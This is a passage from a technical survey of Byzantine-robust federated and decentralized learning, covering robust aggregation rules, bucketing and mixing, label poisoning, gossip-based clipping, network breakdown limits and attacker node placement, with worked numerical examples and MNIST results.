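Allouah and colleagues saw a similar limit when ten honest nodes, each with images of a single digit, trained a logistic regression on MNIST. One to nine bad nodes sent gradients with the sign reversed. The trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the nodes were bad. This would fit $B^2=2$, but the researchers could estimate $G$ and $B$ only roughly. Some of the failure may also come from the rules, since none provably works up to the breakdown point.

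### Mixing messages before filtering them

Robust rules work better when honest messages are more alike, so the server can blend messages before filtering them. This helps against an attack called mimic, in which the bad nodes all copy one honest node and give its data too much weight. No filter can recognise the copies as false, because an honest node sent the same message.

Suppose four honest nodes send 0, four send 10, and a bad node copies one of the 10s. The honest average is 5, but the median of the nine values is 10.

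In bucketing, the server shuffles the messages, divides them into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With groups of two, the nine messages form four pairs and one single message. In 20 out of 21 random groupings, the median of the five results is 5, and in the remaining one it is 10. So over many rounds, the data of all the honest nodes influence the result.

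Averaging within buckets also spreads false values, because one adversarial node corrupts its whole bucket. Buckets of size $s$ can therefore multiply the corrupted share by up to $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing reduces the squared error of Krum and the geometric median to order $\delta\zeta^2$, as long as the corrupted share after bucketing stays below a quarter for Krum and a half for the geometric median. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters.

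Nearest-neighbour mixing, from another 2023 paper by Allouah and colleagues, replaces each message with the average of the $n-f$ messages closest to it, including itself, instead of using random groups. In the example, $f=1$ and each average covers eight messages. A 0 becomes the average of four 0s and four 10s, which is 5. A 10 becomes the average of five 10s and three 0s, which is 6.25. The median is then 6.25, so the error falls from 5 to 1.25. If the bad node sent 1,000 instead, all eight honest messages would become 5, and the median would also be 5.

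The benefit depends on the robustness coefficient from the previous section, written $\lambda$ there and $\kappa$ here. For losses with $L$-Lipschitz gradients and a step size of $1/L$, Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent with a robust rule reaches an average squared gradient of at most

$$\frac{\kappa\,G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

after enough rounds, provided that $\kappa B^2<1$. The best conceivable coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, would reach the breakdown point exactly. With 25 nodes, five of them bad, it is one third and allows any $B^2$ below 3. The trimmed mean's guaranteed coefficient of 2.7 allows only values below about 0.37. Mixing brings the coefficient of several common rules down to the best possible order, though not to the best possible value. The error then has the right order, but the guarantee still ends before the theoretical breakdown point. The same factor $1-\kappa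 B^2$ appears in the rate of convergence, so heterogeneity can slow training too.

The experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues put numbers on the benefit of bucketing. The following accuracies, in per cent, are for nodes with different digits and buckets of two:

| Rule | No attack | No attack, with buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
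| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

A better baseline for the mimic attack is plain averaging when all nodes have similar data, because the accuracies without an attack come from a test on different data. Copying a node changes little when the data are similar, and accuracy was 93.2%. Against that baseline, the geometric median lost about 14 points to the attack without buckets and 2 points with them. Krum still lost 40 points with buckets. Five bad nodes among 25 can corrupt five of 13 buckets, or 38%, which is more than the quarter that Krum's guarantee covers.

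Plain averaging came within 0.1 points of the best result in every column, but the mimic nodes sent only ordinary messages.

The error that remains under attack can disappear if one model fits all the honest data. Every honest gradient is then zero at the same point, so $G=0$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove convergence to a zero gradient in this case if $B$ is small enough relative to the share of adversarial nodes. They expect large neural networks to come close to $G=0$ because they have enough parameters to fit very different data at once.

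### Guarding against more than flipped labels

An attacker who can change only labels has much less freedom than a Byzantine node. Suppose ten nodes each hold images of a different digit, and one node has false labels. Consider the weight that links the digit 3 to a pixel that is bright only in threes. At the start of training, the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so the node with the threes sends a gradient of $-0.9$ for this weight. The other nine nodes, including the poisoned one, send 0 whatever their labels, because the pixel is dark in all their images.

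The average over the nine honest nodes is $-0.1$, and the plain average over all ten is close to it, at $-0.09$. The median and the trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are both 0. Both rules discard the value from the only node with information about the pixel, so the model cannot learn to use that pixel.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turn this observation into a theorem. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest node's gradient and the honest average, and $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and that average. The error that remains after long training is of order $\delta^2A^2$ with the plain average. With a robust rule it is of order $\rho^2\xi^2$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule and on $\delta$. For softmax regression, a standard linear classifier for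 several classes, they prove that $A$ is finite and no larger in order than $\xi$ if every honest node holds a different class and the poisoned images are of similar size. The squared-gradient errors then have these orders:

| Rule | Order of the error |
|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ |
| Lower limit for any rule | $\delta^2\xi^2$ |

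With 40% of the nodes poisoned, the trimmed mean's error bound is 25 times the plain average's, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the trimmed mean always does worse. The lower bound does show that no rule can achieve an error of smaller order than the plain average's in this setting.

This limit contains $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\xi^2$ is the largest squared difference, whereas the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues contains $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ is the average squared difference. The two agree because the average understates how unusual the nodes are when only a few are unusual. In the ten-node example, $\zeta^2=4$ and $\xi^2=16$, so $\delta\zeta^2=0.8$ and $\delta^2\xi^2=0.64$.

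Peng and colleagues poisoned one of ten nodes. On MNIST with softmax regression, plain averaging was clearly the least accurate method when all nodes had similar data, while the robust rules stayed close to the accuracy of training without an attack. When each node held a single class, plain averaging was the most accurate, although every method fell short of the attack-free result. Some of that shortfall was unavoidable because the poisoned node held all the training images of one digit, so even a rule that excluded the node completely would have had no correctly labelled examples of that digit.

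Peng and colleagues also varied how unevenly the digits were spread across the nodes and how many labels the poisoned node flipped. With the most uneven split, plain averaging was best whether the node flipped none of its labels, some or all. They recommend averaging when the nodes' data differ enough, or when poisoned gradients differ from the honest average by about as much as honest ones do. To rely on it, the designer would have to be sure that no node can send false messages.

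### What poisoned data can imitate

A Byzantine node can imitate data poisoning by training on poisoned data and sending the result, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes. Less obviously, data poisoning can also imitate a Byzantine node. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* for personalised learning, in which each user trains a local model $\theta_n$ and a penalty such as $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|^2$ keeps it close to a shared model $\rho$.

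Their proof shows in two steps how false data can replace false gradients. First, if the false gradients converge, some fixed local model would affect the shared model in almost the same way. Second, the attacker labels examples as that local model would and supplies enough of them that training reproduces the model.

Suppose ten honest users have enough data to keep their local models at 0, and an attacker wants the shared model to be 1. With the squared penalty, the shared model is the average of all eleven local models, so the attacker needs a local model of 11. The attacker can get one by supplying enough examples that fit it.

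The theorem has several conditions:

- The losses are convex and the step size is constant.
- The false gradients converge, and so does the shared model.
- A user with enough consistent data ends up with a local model that fits them, whatever the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for linear and logistic regression.
- The attacker can supply any data, in any amount.

The last condition can be hard to meet. In linear regression, one false example is enough, but its features must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. The attacker can instead use examples of normal size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. In a test on MNIST, Farhadkhani and colleagues needed 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones.

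The equivalence does not make every system vulnerable. When the researchers replaced the squared penalty with the plain distance $\lambda\|\rho-\theta_n\|$, their gradient attack failed, because no user can then pull on the shared model with a force greater than $\lambda$. The theorem does not cover deep networks as a whole, in which many parameter settings give the same function. It can apply to the last layer if the earlier layers are fixed and the attacker can produce inputs with the required internal representation.

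### Errors on training data and on new data

The equivalence concerns which models an attacker can produce. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) bound the generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. Their bound uses uniform stability, which is the most that the loss on any example can change when one honest training example is replaced.

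The main results concern a rule called SMEA. It chooses the set of $n-f$ gradients whose maximum variance across all directions is smallest, then averages them. For single numbers, the chosen set is the $n-f$ values with the smallest variance.

Suppose five of 15 nodes are bad, and the loss limits gradients to between $-1$ and 1. Five honest nodes send 1 and the other five send $-1$. Bad nodes that only have poisoned data can send at most 1. If they all send 1, the rule picks the ten 1s and returns 1. Byzantine nodes can exceed the limit and send 2. The five 1s and five 2s then have a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the honest values, so the rule picks them and returns their mean, 1.5.

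Byzantine nodes can also react to what they observe. If one honest example changes, they can switch to sending an enormous value. The rule then drops their values and returns roughly the honest average of 0. After $T$ rounds with step size $\gamma$, the models trained with and without that change are about $1.5\gamma T$ apart. Poisoned nodes cannot do this because they choose their data before training starts.

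Poisoned data can still make the result unstable. With three nodes and $f=1$, SMEA averages the closest pair of gradients. If the gradients are $0$, $-1$ and $0.99$, the closest pair is $0$ and $0.99$, and SMEA returns $0.495$. Changing one of the first node's 100 examples may move that node's gradient to $-0.01$. The closest pair is then $-0.01$ and $-1$, and SMEA returns $-0.505$.

For convex losses, if $f$ of the $n$ nodes poison their data, they add a term of order $f/(n-f)$ to the stability bound. If the bad nodes are Byzantine and make up at least a third of the total, the worst case is at least of order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$. With 15 nodes, the two terms are 0.5 and 1 for five bad nodes, and 0.88 and 2.65 for seven. Boudou and colleagues have not proved that the orders differ for smaller shares of bad nodes, although Byzantine nodes also did more damage in their simulations. The simulations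 and the proof about generalisation both use an artificial problem with one example per node, so the size of the gap on real data is still unknown.

Training error does not show the same gap. The lower bound on training error holds even when adversaries can only poison data, and the best robust rules achieve error of the same order against Byzantine nodes. Boudou and colleagues credit this finding to earlier work, including a 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and others.

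### Why the findings are compatible

The results differ in what the attacker may change and in what they measure:

| Result | What the attacker may change | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | Any of his data, without limit | The models he can steer training to |
| Peng and colleagues | Labels only | The errors of plain averaging and robust rules |
| Boudou and colleagues | Any of his data, but only before training | The effect of one honest example on the result |

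Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that poisoning data is equivalent to sending false gradients when the attacker has unlimited data. An attacker who can only relabel existing images does not meet that condition, so plain averaging can still be the best choice against flipped labels. The theorem also assumes that the false gradients converge, whereas the Byzantine nodes in the stability proof change their messages in response to the honest data. Two attacks can therefore produce the same model on one training set but respond differently when an honest example changes.

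### The attacker in the support vector machine game

Zhang and Zhu's attacker corrupts only the data, and the algorithm still computes the messages. Such an attacker can still be powerful. In the two-node ADMM example, where the first node has the loss $(w-1)^2$, an attacker who can choose any data can give the second node the loss $(w-17)^2$. Both nodes then settle at 9, just as if the second node had sent 9 in every round. In Zhang and Zhu's game, the learner's protection comes from the limit on how far the attacker can change the data.

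Label flipping meets the main condition of Peng and colleagues, that the disturbance $A$ is bounded. An example that is misclassified or inside the margin contributes $-yx$ to the gradient of the hinge loss, and any other example contributes nothing. Flipping the label changes this contribution by at most twice the length of $x$, so the bound on $A$ depends on the features and not on the attacker.

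When an attacker shifts the features instead, the disturbance grows with the size of the shifts. The budgets in the Spambase tests make $A$ finite but enormous, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer plain averaging. A range check on the features would bring $A$ much closer to the normal differences between nodes.

An undefended distributed support vector machine is the counterpart of plain averaging, because ADMM minimises the sum of all the nodes' losses. Zhang and Zhu gave every node examples from the same source. In the experiments of Peng and colleagues, robust rules handled flipped labels better than plain averaging when the data were distributed this way. Among hospitals with very different patients, undefended training might do better than a filter that discards unusual parameters. This is only a prediction, because the theorems of Peng and colleagues assume a server and a smooth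 loss, and the distributed support vector machine has neither.

The stability bound for poisoning applies even less directly, because it requires the attacker to fix his data before training, while Zhang and Zhu's algorithm lets him choose new shifts in every round. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a node show that it calculated each message from data it had committed to at the start, without revealing those data. Such proofs would rule out false messages and new shifts during training. They could also confirm that every value lies in an allowed range, but they would not detect a false label or a plausible false measurement present from the start.

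## Training on sparse networks with Byzantine neighbours, 2021 to 2026

Unlike a central server, which receives every node's messages, a node in a sparse network receives messages only from its neighbours. Byzantine nodes can therefore send most of the messages that one node receives, even if they are rare in the network as a whole. For example, if 5 of 50 nodes are Byzantine and placed at random, and every node has four neighbours, then about two of the 45 honest nodes will have at least two Byzantine neighbours, which is half or more of the nodes they receive messages from.

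A Byzantine node can also send its neighbours different messages, and honest nodes' models drift apart because each node averages a different set of messages. Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026) measured this drift for BALANCE, a 2024 method, in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*. Like Zhang and Zhu's verification, BALANCE makes each node ignore neighbours whose parameters are too far from its own, but in BALANCE the allowed distance shrinks as training goes on. Ten nodes with very different data, some with flipped labels, learned to classify pictures of clothing. After training, the accuracy of their models ranged from 35% to 69%.

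### Averaging agreement

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) showed in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* that learning among fully connected peers is equivalent to a problem they call averaging agreement. Each honest node starts with a vector, and the honest nodes must end with vectors as close together as required. The average of these final vectors must also lie within $C\Delta$ of the average of the honest starting vectors, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two honest starting vectors and $C$ is a constant. Approximate agreement, by contrast, only requires the final vectors to stay within the range of the honest starting vectors.

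A method for averaging agreement can be turned into a learning method. In each round, the nodes run it on their gradients, take a step, and then run it on their parameters to stop the models from drifting apart. Conversely, a learning method also solves averaging agreement if it can learn when each node has the loss $\tfrac12\|w-x\|^2$, where $x$ is the node's starting vector. This is because the average of these losses is lowest at the average of the vectors.

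Limits on one problem therefore apply to the other. Take the previous section's example as the starting vectors, with eight of ten nodes favouring 0 and the other two, which may be liars, favouring 5. If the two are liars, $\Delta$ is 0 and the answer must be 0. A method cannot tell this case from the one where all ten are honest, so it must answer 0 there too. The average is then 1 and $\Delta=5$, so no method can have a $C$ below 0.2 here.

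El-Mhamdi and colleagues gave two methods that work even if messages can take any length of time to arrive. One averages the most compact group of vectors. Its $C$ is of the best possible order, but it needs at least $6f+1$ nodes. The other combines a trimmed mean with a broadcast procedure that stops nodes from sending contradictory values. It needs only $3f+1$ nodes but has a weaker bound on $C$.

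### ClippedGossip

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, dropped the requirement that every pair of nodes can communicate. Gossip here means repeated averaging with neighbours. Their method applies centred clipping at every node, with the node's own model as the reference vector. In each round, node $i$ does the following:

1. It takes a step along its momentum, which gives it the parameters $x_i$.
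2. It sends $x_i$ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It shortens any difference $x_j-x_i$ that is longer than its clipping radius $\tau_i$.
4. It adds a weighted sum of these differences to its own parameters:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\sum_j W_{ij}\,(x_j-x_i)\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau_i}{\|x_j-x_i\|}\Bigr).$$

Suppose a node at 0 gives a weight of 0.2 to each of four neighbours. Three are honest and hold $-1$, 1 and 2, and the fourth is Byzantine and sends 100. Plain averaging would move the node to 20.4. With $\tau_i=2.45$, the false value counts as 2.45 and the node moves to 0.89. If the node ignored the false value, it would move to 0.4.

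A larger clipping radius $\tau_i$ lets bad neighbours shift the result more, while a smaller one changes honest messages more. Let $\delta_i$ be the total weight of the node's bad neighbours, and let $S_i$ be the weighted sum of squared distances to its honest ones. Bad neighbours shift the result by at most $\delta_i\tau_i$, and clipping honest messages shifts it by at most $S_i/\tau_i$. The sum of these bounds is smallest when $\tau_i=\sqrt{S_i/\delta_i}$, and the total error is then at most $2\sqrt{\delta_iS_i}$. In the example, $S_i=1.2$ and $\delta_i=0.2$, which gives the radius of 2.45.

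Dezhboro and colleagues point out that a node cannot calculate this radius without knowing which neighbours are honest, so they use one fixed radius for the whole network. A common radius also preserves the honest average, as in the earlier example with nodes at 0 and 10. If those nodes had different radii of 2 and 4, they would move to 1 and 8, and their average would fall from 5 to 4.5.

The harm these errors do depends on how quickly the network averages them out. The spectral gap $\gamma$ measures this speed from 0 to 1. One round of plain averaging among the honest nodes shrinks their disagreement to at most $1-\gamma$ times its previous size. A fully connected network with equal weights has $\gamma=1$ and agrees in one round. A ring of 20 nodes, each weighting itself and its two neighbours equally, has $\gamma\approx0.033$ and may need 21 rounds to halve a disagreement. For a ring of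 50, $\gamma$ is about 0.005 and halving can take about 130 rounds.

He and colleagues prove that, with the ideal radius, one round of clipped averaging multiplies the disagreement by at most

$$1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest $\delta_i$ and $c$ is a constant. This is below 1 only if $\delta<\gamma^2/c^2$, which is a severe condition on sparse networks. If one node in the ring of 20 is bad, the honest nodes form a line with $\gamma\approx0.009$, and the two next to the liar give it a weight of one third. The guarantee would then need $c$ to be below 0.016.

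When the condition holds, the squared gradient remaining after training is of order $\delta\zeta^2/\gamma^2$, where $\zeta^2$ measures the heterogeneity of the honest nodes' data and $\gamma$ is the spectral gap. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives the bound for training with a server, and halving $\gamma$ makes the bound four times as large.

### Two clusters and a bridge

A network with two clusters shows why slow mixing helps an attacker. Suppose two groups of ten honest nodes are each fully connected, and a single link joins node A in the first group to node B in the second. Every node in the first group has the loss $w^2$, and every node in the second has $(w-10)^2$. The best common model is $w=5$, but without the link the groups would settle at 0 and 10.

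Now suppose that A and B each have one liar attached. When the groups are at 0 and 10, A receives 10 from B and $-10$ from its liar. If A gives both the same weight and clips them to the same length, they cancel and A stays at 0. B's liar sends 20, which cancels A's 0 in the same way, so B stays at 10. Neither group ever learns from the other, although only two of the 22 nodes are liars. Two liars would still be enough if each group had 1,000 nodes.

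W-MSR with $f=1$ fails here even without the Byzantine nodes, as it did on the two linked groups described earlier. If A evaluates its neighbours only by the values they send, it has no basis for choosing 10 over $-10$.

### How many liars a sparse graph tolerates

Wu, Chen and Ling (2023), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, identified two problems with using aggregation rules designed for a central server in a network of peers. Honest nodes receive different inputs, so they get different results after filtering, and filtering gives some honest nodes more influence than others. They judge a rule by how far its result can be from a weighted average of the honest inputs, relative to the spread of those inputs. The honest nodes are guaranteed to stay close to one another only if this ratio is below a limit that depends on the network's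 spectral gap.

Their own rule, iterative outlier scissor, averages all the values, discards the neighbour's value farthest from that average, and repeats until it has discarded one value for each suspected Byzantine neighbour. The node in the clipping example calculates an average of 20.4, discards the 100 and moves to 0.5, the plain average of its own value and the three that remain.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, in work that first appeared in 2024 and became *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2025), looked for the breakdown point itself. They describe the graph by its algebraic connectivity, $\mu$. If we give the honest nodes any values $x_i$ that add up to zero but are not all zero, $\mu$ is the smallest possible value of

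$$\frac{\sum_{\text{links}}(x_i-x_j)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

A small $\mu$ means that the graph has parts with few links between them. In the example with two clusters, giving the nodes in one cluster the value 1 and those in the other $-1$ shows that $\mu$ is at most 0.2.

If every honest node may have up to $b$ bad neighbours, no method can succeed on all graphs with $\mu\le 2b$. The case $\mu=2b$ follows from the problem of the three generals, with three groups of ten nodes in place of the generals. Each group is fully connected, and every node is also linked to two nodes in each of the other groups. All the nodes in one group may be bad. No method can then bring the two honest groups to agreement without signatures, by the same simulation argument as before. Each honest node has two bad neighbours out of 13, so $b=2$, and the honest nodes' graph has $\mu=4=2b$.

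When all $H$ honest nodes are linked to one another, $\mu=H$. The requirement $\mu>2b$ then becomes $H>2b$, so the network needs more than $3b$ nodes in total, the same bound as in 1980. Gaucher and colleagues also gave a clipping rule that comes close to this limit.

The condition $\mu>2b$ is stricter than the robustness condition for W-MSR. If the honest nodes' graph is not $(b+1)$-robust, it contains two groups in which every node has at most $b$ neighbours outside its own group. If each node in the first group has the value 1 divided by that group's size, each node in the second has −1 divided by that group's size, and all other nodes have 0, then the ratio above is at most $2b$, because $(x_i-x_j)^2\le2x_i^2+2x_j^2$ for every link. A graph with $\mu>2b$ is therefore $(b+1)$-robust, and W-MSR reaches agreement on it.

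A graph can be robust enough for W-MSR without meeting the spectral condition. One example starts with five fully connected nodes and links each of 95 new nodes to the three added just before it. The resulting long strip is 3-robust, so W-MSR tolerates one bad neighbour per honest node, but its $\mu$ is below 0.02, far short of the 2 that the spectral condition requires. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which shows only that some graphs with such a low $\mu$ fail.

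The spectral analysis requires a stricter condition, but it also bounds how fast the honest nodes agree and how far their average moves. Robustness guarantees only that they agree on a value within their range. On large graphs, calculating $\mu$ is also much faster than checking robustness.

### Gradient tracking with dropped links

With a constant step size of 0.1, distributed gradient descent left the nodes with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-5)^2$ stuck at 2.6 and 3.4. Gradient tracking closes this gap. Each node keeps an estimate $y_i$ of the average gradient and shares it along with its model:

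$$x_i\leftarrow\sum_jW_{ij}x_j-\alpha y_i,\qquad y_i\leftarrow\sum_jW_{ij}y_j+(\text{new gradient}-\text{old gradient}).$$

The nodes start at 1 and 5, both move to 3, then to 2.6 and 3.4, then to 3.08 and 2.92, and converge to 3.

These estimates give liars a second way to interfere. Without attacks, the average of the $y_i$ equals the average gradient. A false estimate shifts that average, and the ordinary update never removes the shift. Dezhboro and colleagues clip both kinds of message, but small shifts still accumulate, so they also offer a "leaky" version that multiplies the old estimates by $1-\beta$ in every round. If liars can shift the average by at most $z$ per round, the accumulated error never exceeds $(1-\beta)z/\beta$, which is $9z$ when $\beta=0.1$.

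The method also drops links at random, with suspicious ones dropped more often. Each pair of neighbours calculates a score $s$ between 0 and 8 from the distances between their models and between their gradient estimates. In the experiments, nodes always used a link if $s\le3$ and otherwise used it with probability $e^{-(s-3)}$. A Byzantine neighbour that sends the exact opposite of a node's model and estimate scores almost 8, so the node uses that link in about 0.7% of rounds.

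Dezhboro and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 20 nodes, four of them bad. Each node had four neighbours, and the mix of digits differed between nodes. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Without leak | With leak | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed, enlarged honest average | 86.5 | 86.9 | 82.6 |
| Small deviations, as in Baruch and colleagues | 5.9 | 88.3 | 84.0 |
| Messages that oppose the honest gradient | 84.2 | 86.7 | 84.6 |

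Randomly dropping links failed under the second attack. Nodes used 33% of their links to Byzantine neighbours but only 21% of their links to honest ones, because the Byzantine neighbours sent more typical messages. The protection must therefore have come from the clipping and the leak. Even under the first attack, where dropping worked as intended, nodes used only 13% of their links to honest neighbours.

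The proof for the leaky version requires the honest nodes to form a connected graph and the average loss to be strongly convex. Its error bound grows as the honest nodes mix more slowly. The proof also limits the weight of bad neighbours, more tightly the longer training lasts. The tests exceeded both this limit and the proof's maximum step size, so the accuracies above are experimental evidence only.

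### Identifying the liars

Clipping and filtering leave some error because Byzantine nodes keep some influence. Zhang, Qian and colleagues try to remove these nodes altogether in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026). Honest nodes first train for a while with an existing robust method, such as BALANCE or iterative outlier scissor. They then test their neighbours once, cut the links from those they suspect and continue with ordinary training.

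For the test, every node splits some of its data into two random halves and sends its neighbours a gradient computed on each half. The recipient robustly estimates the typical gradient and subtracts this estimate from each of the neighbour's two gradients. The neighbour's score is the inner product of the two differences. If the neighbour is honest, the differences are mostly independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If its data come from another source, both differences point the same way and the score is large and positive.

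The node uses the negative scores to estimate how many honest neighbours a given threshold would wrongly remove. Suppose seven honest neighbours score $-3$, $-1.8$, $-1$, $-0.5$, $0.6$, $1.2$ and $2.4$, and four Byzantine neighbours score 20, 25, 30 and 40. The node looks for the lowest threshold $r$ at which the number of scores below $-r$ is at most 20% of the number above $r$. When $r$ is just above 1.8, one score is below $-r$ and five are above $r$, which meets the 20% limit. The node therefore removes all four Byzantine neighbours and the honest neighbour that scored 2.4.

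After these cuts, one node may accept messages from another that no longer accepts messages from it, which would give some nodes too much influence. The method estimates each node's influence and rescales its gradient steps to compensate. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the test finds every Byzantine node and the honest nodes remain connected, the average squared gradient falls to zero as $1/\sqrt{HK}$ for $H$ honest nodes and $K$ rounds, the same order as without an attack.

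The test requires all honest nodes to draw their data from the same source. An honest hospital with unusual patients would appear Byzantine, for the reasons given in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues also model a bad node as one whose data come from a different distribution. Because the test is not repeated, a Byzantine node could send honest gradients during it and false ones afterwards.

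The experiments used 150 nodes, 20% of them Byzantine, and linked each pair with probability one half. On MNIST, when Byzantine nodes sent the reverse of the honest average gradient, iterative outlier scissor reached 10.9% accuracy on its own and 97.4% with the test. BALANCE reached 97.2% on its own and 97.3% with the test, so the test's benefit depends heavily on the method used first.

On MNIST, the test found every Byzantine neighbour but also removed honest ones. Honest neighbours made up less than 20% of all removals according to the paper's text, but up to 39.9% in its results. At 39.9%, a node with about 75 neighbours, 15 of them Byzantine, would remove about ten of its 60 honest neighbours.

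A network this dense can tolerate such losses, but a node with four neighbours could become isolated. The theorem on staying connected requires the average number of neighbours to be greater than $4(\ln m)^3$, where $m$ is the number of nodes. If half of all pairs are linked, meeting this condition takes about 5,000 nodes with 2,500 neighbours each, far more than in the experiments.

### Agreeing on a list of updates

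Li and colleagues return to the approach of 1980, in which all honest nodes first agree on a common list. Every node starts the round with the same model and trains it on its own data. The nodes then agree on a common subset of updates and combine them by a fixed rule, so they all end the round with the same model. The method needs at least $3f+1$ nodes, and it avoids the problems of sparse networks by requiring that every pair of nodes can communicate.

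A node sends its update to all the others, and each recipient repeats what it received to the rest. The nodes accept an update only if $n-f$ of them repeat the same version. With ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, this takes seven matching reports. Accepting two versions of one update would take 14 reports. The seven honest nodes repeat only one version each and the three Byzantine nodes can repeat both, which makes at most 13 reports, so the nodes can accept only one version. The nodes then vote on which updates to include. The resulting common subset has at least $n-f$ updates, and more than half of them come from honest nodes.

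Nodes can agree on the list of updates even when some of those updates are bad. A version of the method that simply averaged the list did nearly as well as training with a server when bad nodes sent contradictory updates, but clearly worse than the full method when they flipped labels. The full method also gives each node a trust score, based on comparing its update with those of other nodes, as Krum does, and with the node's own earlier updates.

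In the comparison with BALANCE, some of the ten nodes had flipped labels. When all nodes had similar data, the full method was 88.6% accurate on pictures of clothing, compared with an average of 82% for BALANCE. With very different data, the figures were 68.3% and 55%. Part of this lead was present without any attack, when the full method scored 69.4% and BALANCE 63% on very different data. Each BALANCE node also received messages from only five neighbours, so the tests do not separate the effect of agreement from that of receiving messages from every node.

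Each node must handle a number of messages that grows as $n^2$, and Li and colleagues tested no more than 13 nodes. Agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small model but seconds to tens of seconds for larger image classifiers. They call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours. On their graphics processors, a round took only 3 to 10 seconds, so agreement on a large model could take longer than training.

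### Where the liars sit

Most tests of these methods place the bad nodes at random or in fixed positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, let the attacker choose. Their attacker knows the graph and looks for the $m$ nodes whose influence on honest nodes, summed over the $T$ rounds of training, is greatest. With $W$ as the matrix of averaging weights, the influence of a set of bad nodes is

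$$\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\ \sum_{k\ \text{bad}}(W^t)_{ik}.$$

The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the share of node $i$'s value after $t$ rounds of averaging that originally came from node $k$. Computing the score requires no training runs, so an attacker can start with the best single node, keep adding the next best, and then try swapping selected nodes for others.

In a star with one hub and four outer nodes, where every link has a weight of 0.2, a bad hub scores 0.2 after one round and a bad outer node scores 0.05. After 30 rounds, the hub scores 6 and the outer node about 5.25. A bad node's position matters most when training is short, because false information from any node eventually spreads evenly across the network.

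The main tests used MNIST with 50 nodes, five of them bad, similar data at every node, plain averaging and 30 rounds. In one attack, the bad nodes planted a backdoor that made the model read any digit with a small white square as 0. The table shows how often this worked at honest nodes, in per cent, for four of the six kinds of network:

| Network | Random | Most neighbours | Highest score found by swaps |
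|---|---|---|---|
| A few hubs with many links | 19.7 | 49.6 | 59.5 |
| Dense core, sparse edge | 17.0 | 50.4 | 60.6 |
| Ring of small, fully connected groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 32.3 | 29.3 | 48.9 |

The placement of bad nodes can also change how well a defence appears to work. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated tests of BALANCE with 20 nodes, four of them bad. With the bad nodes in their original positions, the backdoor worked 39.2% of the time on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. Moving them to high-scoring positions raised these figures to 99.8% and 82.4%. The search for these positions does not limit how many bad neighbours an honest node can have, so some honest nodes may have had more than BALANCE is meant to withstand.

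Zhang and Zhu found that attacks on the distributed support vector machine did more harm at well-connected nodes, such as the hub of a star. The new results agree for networks with hubs or a dense core. But in networks that link only nearby nodes, attacking the nodes with the most neighbours did no more harm than attacking nodes chosen at random. The best-connected nodes in such networks tend to lie close together, so they influence many of the same honest nodes and have little effect on distant ones.

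## Games with a first mover, repeated play and self-interested participants, 2011 to 2026

An attacker who studies a network before deciding which nodes to corrupt moves second, after the designer has chosen the graph and the defence. In Zhang and Zhu's support vector machine game, moving second brings no advantage, because the game is zero-sum and the value of a saddle point is the same whoever moves first. In the introduction's example, the learner makes 10 errors either way.

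Attackers often want something other than the learner's errors, such as money, and the order in which the players move can then matter. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds.

### A commitment that changes the attack

Suppose that training method B causes two more errors than A whichever node the attacker corrupts, but takes most of the profit out of corrupting node 1:

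| | Attack on node 1 | Attack on node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses A | 10 errors, profit 5 | 4 errors, profit 3 |
| Learner uses B | 12 errors, profit 1 | 6 errors, profit 3 |

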